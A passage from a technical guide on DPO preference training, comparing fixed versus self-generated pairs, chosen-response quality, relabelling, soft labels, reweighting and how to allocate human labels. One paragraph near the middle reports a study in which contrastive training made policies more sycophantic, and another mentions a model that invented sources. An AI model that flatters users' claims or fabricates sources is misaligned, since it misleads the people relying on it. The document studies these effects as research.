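A maths problem usually has one right answer, and the policy mainly has to learn which of its own attempts are wrong. A story or book recommendation can be good in many ways, so learning from several other models' responses could be more useful. Li and Khashabi checked whether length explained the pattern and found that the advantage of the policy's own responses didn't grow with longer answers.

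These differences are small, though, and a category with 100 prompts would have a margin of error of about nine points at these win rates. The losses on creative writing and recommendations could easily be chance. The advantage in maths and coding has more support from other studies, including the large online gains in maths that Lanchantin and colleagues found. But their chat model also improved far more with online generation than with fixed pairs. Those pairs came from the starting model, so they lacked the variety that Li and Khashabi think helps with open-ended requests.

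### Mixing the two in equal parts

Li and Khashabi also trained on half fixed pairs and half pairs from the policy itself, keeping the total number of pairs the same. They used two models and repeated the comparison on HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Pairs | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 |
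|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| Fixed | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| Own | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| Half of each | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

The mixture clearly helped Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had no earlier preference training. For Llama-3.1 on UltraFeedback, it beat fixed data by only 1.5 points, well within the margin of error of about three points. The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 6.03 points over using one source, which matches only the Tülu results. The same calculation for Llama-3.1 gives 3.0 points.

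Mixing was also slightly better than HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on new responses instead of adding new pairs. On UltraFeedback, the difference was 2.5 points for Tülu and 1.5 for Llama-3.1.

Equal shares did best among the proportions Li and Khashabi tried. Pan and colleagues found no benefit in going from 10% to 20%, but they replaced only the rejected responses, so the two results don't conflict. A team could start with equal shares and has no strong reason to tune the ratio extensively.

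Fixed data may help through variety, but the cheaper approach of making a model's own samples more varied didn't have the same effect, and the extra variety came mostly from worse answers. Sampling Llama-3.1 at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 gave win rates of 26.9%, 26.8% and 26.2%, all below the mixture. Explicitly prompting it for different answers gave 21.4%, which is worse than no training.

Sun and colleagues found that training Llama-3 on its own responses brought three times the gain of training it on UltraFeedback's, while Li and Khashabi found almost no difference for Llama-3.1 with prompts from the same dataset. The two studies used different judges and model versions, and Li and Khashabi acknowledge that they may not have found the best training settings. A gap of several points between the two kinds of data in one experiment may therefore not carry over even to a closely related model.

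### How good the chosen responses must be

Pan and colleagues claim that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations.

| Dataset | What changed | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Chosen responses improved from low to best, rejected always worst | 25.8 to 36.5 |
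| UltraFeedback | Rejected responses worsened from high to worst, chosen always best | 33.6 to 36.5 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Chosen responses improved from low to best, rejected always worst | 15.2 to 20.9 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Rejected responses worsened from high to worst, chosen always best | 19.6 to 20.9 |

Improving the chosen response in a pair also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

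The Open Assistant 2 results are the most relevant to the team because that dataset had only 4,603 prompts. Even so few pairs raised the win rate from 12.7% to 20.9% when the chosen responses were the best available, but accuracy on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 74.3% to 72.3%. With low-quality chosen responses, IFEval accuracy fell to 66.5%.

Pan and colleagues see further support in their version of online DPO, where the chosen responses are fixed and their quality limits what the policy can learn. Full online generation doesn't have this limit, because the chosen responses can improve with the policy.

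#### Weak pairs in the right order

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a policy can learn much from chosen responses no better than its own, which suggests that those responses don't set a ceiling. They started from the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT model and used no judge. A small model wrote every chosen response, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response.

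| Chosen over rejected | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's average score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | Mostly much stronger models | 63.0 |

Averaged over 11 benchmarks, a policy trained on pairs that prefer a 3B model's response to a 1.5B model's scored as well as one trained on the original Tülu 3 data, whose GPT-4o labels alone cost about $10,000. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the small models' responses instead, it chose the larger model's response 80.5% of the time, and the resulting policy scored 62.9, no better than when the larger model's response was always preferred.

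A simpler experiment shows how this is possible. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally put 5.9 bold headings in an answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The policy learned from the pairs to add headings and added far more than any example contained, as the formula with the exponent 1/β suggests. DPO could amplify any unintended difference between the chosen and rejected responses in the same way.

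Geng and colleagues' findings contradict Pan and colleagues' less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen responses matters when they are much worse than the policy's own, as with Qwen 1.5B. Improving them beyond the policy's level brought little more. The effect also depends on the benchmark. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, chosen quality changed AlpacaEval 2 scores by as much as 10.7 points but school maths scores by less than three. A small team can reasonably aim for chosen responses at least as good as the policy's, paired with clearly worse ones.

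To find how large the quality gap between paired responses should be, Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Gains grew with the gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse. They suspect that the policy unlearns good behaviour when both responses are much better than its own and both lose probability during training.

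Downloading excellent responses isn't enough if the rejected ones are excellent too. This may also explain why Tang and colleagues gained so little from pairs written entirely by a strong policy, and why Llama-3's pairs helped the untrained Zephyr less than UltraFeedback's did.

### How far this carries to 2026 models

None of the controlled comparisons above used a policy larger than 8 billion parameters, and all but Geng and colleagues' rely heavily on AlpacaEval 2 and on UltraFeedback, whose responses date from 2023. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 62% of comparisons with those responses, and a current model would probably win more. Zephyr's 12.65 points therefore poorly predict what UltraFeedback would do for a new chat model. The finding that the value of fixed data depends on how the policy's responses compare with those in the dataset is more likely to hold for newer models.

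Theory gives one reason to expect smaller gains from weak pairs as policies improve. Geng and colleagues analyse a simple yes-or-no classifier that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. They describe the quality of each by α, the cosine of the angle between its weights and the ideal ones, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. The useful part of the training signal is

(α_chosen − α_rejected) × (1 − α_student²)

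Learning succeeds if this useful signal outweighs any errors that the teachers share with the student. The last factor is about 0.65 for a student that is right 70% of the time and 0.10 for one that is right 90% of the time, so the same two teachers give the better student less than a sixth as much useful signal as the weaker one. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, but accidental differences between two teachers should still matter more when the policy is already closer to being right.

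Results with newer models are mixed. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's responses made its model worse, while DPO on pairs that preferred those responses to Qwen3-0.6B's brought strong gains in maths and coding. But in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from the same two Qwen3 models improved Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by only 0.17 points on average over seven benchmarks, while a public preference mixture improved it by 3.18. The Qwen3 pairs also improved OLMo-2-1B, the model for which the public mixture was designed, by less than a point, so a mismatch between model and dataset doesn't seem to explain the small gains.

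Using preference pairs from a weaker outside model is no safer. In *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on aya-3B's pairs and saw gains of at most 1.7 points.

Training on pairs from two models can also change a model's behavior in unintended ways. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that policies became more likely to go along with users' claims after training to prefer Qwen3-32B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's, even though the prompts were unrelated to agreement. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses removed the effect. Teams using these pairs should test for such changes, because reading the training data may not reveal them.

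Developers still use other models' responses to teach behaviour that their own model doesn't yet show. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model that often invented sources and failed to call its search tools. Its developers took other models' partial attempts at research tasks and, at points where the decision mattered, paired a better next step with a worse one. They trained the model on these fixed pairs before reinforcement learning, so that it would already know how to use the tools.

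## Getting more from a small or old dataset

A team can get more from its 5,000 old pairs without building a fully online system. It can correct the labels, replace them with probabilities, give some pairs more weight than others, or buy a few new labels where they will help most. The first three need only the stored responses, but they can't add an answer that the file lacks, so correcting a new mistake such as promising refunds still takes some new responses.

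### Relabelling the old pairs

Relabelling suits a team whose standard has changed but whose prompts and responses are still useful:

1. Write the current guidelines into a judge's instructions, and test the judge on pairs that people have just labelled.
2. Have the judge compare the two responses in every stored pair, in both orders, and average its probabilities.
3. Keep the pair if the judge gives the old chosen response a probability of at least 0.7, say.
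4. Drop the pair if the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, because the judge is uncertain, or below 0.3, because the label has flipped.

At the prices assumed earlier, the 10,000 judge calls for 5,000 pairs would cost $30.

Dropping the pairs where the judge disagrees with the old labels can be better than accepting all the judge's labels. Suppose the old labels are right 70% of the time under the current standard, the judge is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two agree on 62% of the pairs, and the shared label is right 90% of the time. Where they disagree, the judge is right only 63% of the time. The last column of the table below multiplies the number of pairs by (2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy of the labels.

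| Training set | Pairs | Accuracy | Equivalent number of perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 5,000 | 70% | 800 |
| Judge's labels | 5,000 | 80% | 1,800 |
| Only pairs on which both agree | 3,100 | 90% | 2,000 |

This calculation fails if the old labels are wrong in a consistent direction. If the team used to want thorough answers and now wants short ones, the policy needs the flipped pairs to learn the new standard. Dropping them leaves pairs ranked the same way under both standards, such as a right deadline over a wrong one, and the policy learns little about length. People should therefore label about 100 of the flipped pairs. The team should swap the labels instead of dropping the pairs if these people agree with the judge on 90, but dropping is safer if they agree on only 60.

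There is little direct evidence for relabelling an outdated dataset. The closest comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues compared three judges. They trained policies only on the judges' probabilities, ignoring the original labels, and the policies still beat the reference model in most comparisons. Stored responses can evidently be useful with new labels, but the standard for judging responses hadn't changed in that experiment.

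### Training on a reward model's probabilities

Because DPO uses only the label, it keeps widening the gap between two responses even if 40% of raters would have preferred the other one. Zhang and colleagues developed a method called DP3O (Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization) to correct this without generating any new responses:

1. Fit a reward model to the stored pairs.
2. Have it estimate, for each pair, the probability p̂ that the chosen response is better.
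3. Mix this probability with the original label to get a *soft label*, q = α + (1 − α) × p̂.
4. Train the policy with the loss

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Here p is the policy's probability that the chosen response is better, which is σ(margin) as in DPO. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the original label counts. When α is 1, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a 60% chance of being better, and α is 0.5. The soft label is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference probability is also 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.39. With β at 0.1, that is a gap of about 14 nats. If the policy goes past that point, the gradient narrows the gap again.

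If the reward model gives the chosen response only a 20% chance of being better, an α of 0.5 produces a soft label of 0.6, and the pair has little effect on training. With α at 0, the soft label would be 0.2, and training would favour the rejected response. An α of at least 0.5 prevents this reversal.

In the controlled experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the methods compared as follows:

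| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| CDPO (the same soft label for every pair) | 54.67% | 0.91 hours |
| DPO | 63.26% | 0.92 hours |
| d-DPO (the policy imitates the reward model's scores) | 64.59% | 1.54 hours |
| DP3O | 67.95% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.69% | 2.67 hours |

CDPO, which softens every label equally, did worse than plain DPO, so uniform softening doesn't explain the gain. The gain seems to come from knowing which comparisons were close.

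DP3O's performance is described in the paper's abstract as "comparable to iterative DPO", but in this experiment it was 4.7 points behind and closed only half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. It took 42% less time, which saves about $9 on the four GPUs used, at $2 per GPU-hour, so at this scale the saving is a poor reason to choose it. Better reasons are that it needs no generation during training and copes well with noisy labels. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, DP3O had the highest win rate, 59.60%, more than four points above the next best method. With 45% flipped, it still slightly improved on the starting model, while iterative DPO made the model much worse.

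The advantage was smaller with larger models. After training on UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with DP3O and 15.1% with DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 19.3% and 18.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. The DPO scores came from an earlier paper. As a side effect, DPO lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on school maths from 46.3% to 38.7%. DP3O lowered it less, to 43.3%.

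Soft labels can also help a team that trains in rounds. Using them for the new responses in iterative DPO raised its final win rate from 72.69% to 74.25%.

DP3O fails when the reward model's probabilities are wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound showing that soft labels reduce the random noise in the training loss but add an error proportional to (1 − α) times the reward model's error. The Pythia experiment favoured the method because the labels were drawn at random from another reward model's probabilities and the fitted model had the same mathematical form.

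A team can check the reward model's probabilities on held-out pairs. Among pairs where the model gives one response a 70% to 80% chance of winning, that response should win about 75% of the time. In the comparison of three judges, even the best judge's probabilities were off by 24 percentage points on average. A reward model fitted to outdated labels will reproduce the outdated standard, so the team needs to relabel the data before fitting the model.

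### Giving more weight to likely responses

DPO treats stored preference pairs alike, regardless of how likely the new model is to write the responses in them. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives more weight to pairs whose responses the new model is more likely to write.

Their reasoning starts with a thought experiment. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy indefinitely, and keep only those that already have a label in the file. Each stored pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities. Multiplying each pair's loss by that product has the same effect without any sampling:

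loss = −w(y⁺) × w(y⁻) × log σ(margin)

Using the actual probabilities as weights would not work, because a few pairs would dominate training. Suppose the responses in one pair have an average log-probability of −0.5 nats per token under the policy, those in another pair average −0.6, and all are 200 tokens long. Each response in the first pair is then e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as probable as each response in the second, and the ratio between the pairs' weights is the square of that.

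Zhou and colleagues therefore average the log-probability over the tokens before taking the exponential. In the example, the weights of the two pairs become 0.37 and 0.30.

Another problem is that these weights are low even for the policy's own responses when the prompt is open-ended and many next words are plausible. The default version of WPO corrects for this by dividing each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point. If three next words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Dividing by this average gives 1.32 for the most likely word and 0.53 for the least likely.

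Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback's stored pairs had a length-controlled win rate of 24.4% with WPO and 20.6% with DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 33.8% and 28.2%. Each figure is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points, so these gains are more reliable than most in this field. WPO also adds almost no computation, because training already computes the probabilities it uses.

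Most of the gain came from weighting by the rejected responses. Weighting pairs only by the rejected response's probability under the policy worked about as well as the full method, while weighting only by the chosen response's probability did worse than DPO in most settings. This makes sense, since discouraging an answer that the policy never gives has little effect.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting doesn't replace new responses. They also ran ordinary DPO on new pairs that combined the policy's own responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. DPO on these pairs reached 37.9% with Mistral and 44.2% with Llama, more than ten points above WPO on the old pairs. But the new pairs also had new labels, and a stronger model had written some of the responses, so using new responses explains only part of the difference.

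*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that WPO isn't a true correction for old data. Old data contains too many of the responses that the old model was most likely to generate. Correcting for this requires weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the model that generated it. WPO leaves out the denominator, which would be right only if the old model generated every response equally often. WPO still consistently improved on DPO in the paper's tests.

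The correct ratios bring back the problem of extreme weights. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) multiplies the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses, using the reference model as the denominator. If each response is 5 nats more likely under the policy than under the reference model, the pair's weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The paper caps the weights to keep training stable, which adds some bias because pairs above the cap count for less than they should. The reference model is also the right denominator only if it generated the responses, so a team using last year's pairs would need the model that generated them.

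As in asynchronous training, the effective sample size shows whether the weights are too uneven. If a dataset of 5,000 pairs has an effective sample size of 150, the policy is in effect learning from 150 pairs, and the team should lower the cap or use per-token weights.

Reweighting helps little when all the stored responses are about equally unlikely, because their weights are then nearly equal. It also doesn't fix one of DPO's weaknesses. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO still depends only on the relative margin, so the chosen response can lose probability.

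### Choosing which pairs people label

A team that can afford some new human labels has to decide which pairs to show the raters. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for choosing pairs, using a large language model in place of human raters. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote responses. A reward model estimated the quality of each response and its own uncertainty, and kept learning as new labels arrived. Each rule picked one pair per prompt, and the researchers used the resulting dataset to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and to train a separate reward model.

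| How the rule picks a pair | Policy's average gain on four benchmarks | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| The comparison with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that might each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| The widest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-32B's response over Qwen3-0.6B's, with no labelling | 13.7 | 10.0 |

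The widest-gap rule gives each response a range of likely scores, then picks the pair with the largest difference between the top of one range and the bottom of the other. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by this rule or a similar one did better than a policy trained on 60,000 random pairs. Most of the gain was on AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA. The widest-gap rule beat random choice by less than two points on school maths and had no advantage on following exact instructions.

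The last row suggests that human labels may add little to such pairs when the goal is to train a policy with DPO. Paying a rater is wasteful if the gap is so wide that anyone could predict the winner. Reward models learned much less from the unlabelled Qwen pairs, so human labels are probably worth more for training the judge.

Oh and colleagues also chose pairs with wide gaps, but random choice did as well or better. In one of the clearest cases, with GPT-5-mini as judge on harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66% after training on selected ones. Their results may differ from those of Melikidze and colleagues because of the responses available. Oh and colleagues chose among samples from a single policy and measured the gap by that policy's own log-ratios, while Melikidze and colleagues had responses from 30 models of very different quality and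 a separate reward model to compare them.

Random choice is therefore a sensible default when all the pairs come from the team's own policy. The slower selection method in Oh and colleagues' experiments took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9. That difference matters less when people do the labelling, because a rater who spends two minutes on each pair needs over two hours for a batch of 64.

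A wide gap also doesn't show whether the policy can still learn from the pair. Zhang and colleagues, whose method chooses prompts before generating any responses, argue that a pair with a clear winner is of little value if the policy already ranks it correctly. A team can leave out pairs where the policy already gives the better response a much higher probability.

Pairs with uncertain outcomes improved the policy least, but they may still be useful for training a judge, as they were for Asghari and colleagues. In the table, uncertain pairs were slightly better than random ones for the reward model, though Melikidze and colleagues treat differences under two points on that benchmark as noise.

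### Dividing 1,000 labels

A team that can pay for 1,000 new labels can use them to test the judge, train the judge, train the policy or test the finished policy. The same label can train both the judge and the policy, but a label used for training is no longer useful for testing.

A reasonable plan is to spend 200 labels on a first test of the judge, using recent prompts and the current policy's responses, and to reserve 300 for a final comparison between the new policy and the starting model. The result of the first test decides what to do with the other 500:

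| Judge's agreement with people | How to use the next 500 labels |
|---|---|
| 80% | Check 100 flipped labels in the old file, and retest the judge with 200 pairs after each of two rounds |
| 68% | Train the judge with 400 and retest it with 100 |
| 55% | Train the policy directly on 500 pairs of its own responses |

These proportions are an untested starting point, but a rough calculation supports the order. If people are right 85% of the time, 500 of their labels are worth about 245 perfect ones. A judge that is right 70% of the time can label 10,000 new pairs, which are worth 1,600 perfect labels. If the judge is right only 55% of the time, the same 10,000 are worth 100, so the human labels are better. The two sources are equally useful when the judge is right about 58% of the time. In practice, the judge should be well above that, because its errors are rarely random.

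Four hundred labels are far too few to train a reward model from scratch. Melikidze and colleagues needed about 40,000 pairs to match a reward model trained on the full dataset without active selection. The team should start from a downloaded reward model or one fitted to its relabelled pairs, and remove the old labels that contradict the current standard. If 1,200 old labels that favour long answers are left in, they will outnumber the 400 new ones by three to one.

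If the judge is a prompted model, the team will want to read its mistakes and rewrite its instructions. The team should use only half of the first 200 pairs for this and leave the other half unread, because any pair that influences the instructions will make the revised judge look better than it is. In the middle case, the 100 unread pairs and the 100 new ones can then serve as a second test of 200 pairs that had no influence on the instructions, with a margin of error of about six points.

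The final comparison needs enough labels to detect a modest gain, even though those labels don't improve the model. With 300 comparisons, the margin of error is just under six points. With only 100, it would be about ten, and the team couldn't tell a win rate of 58% from no improvement.
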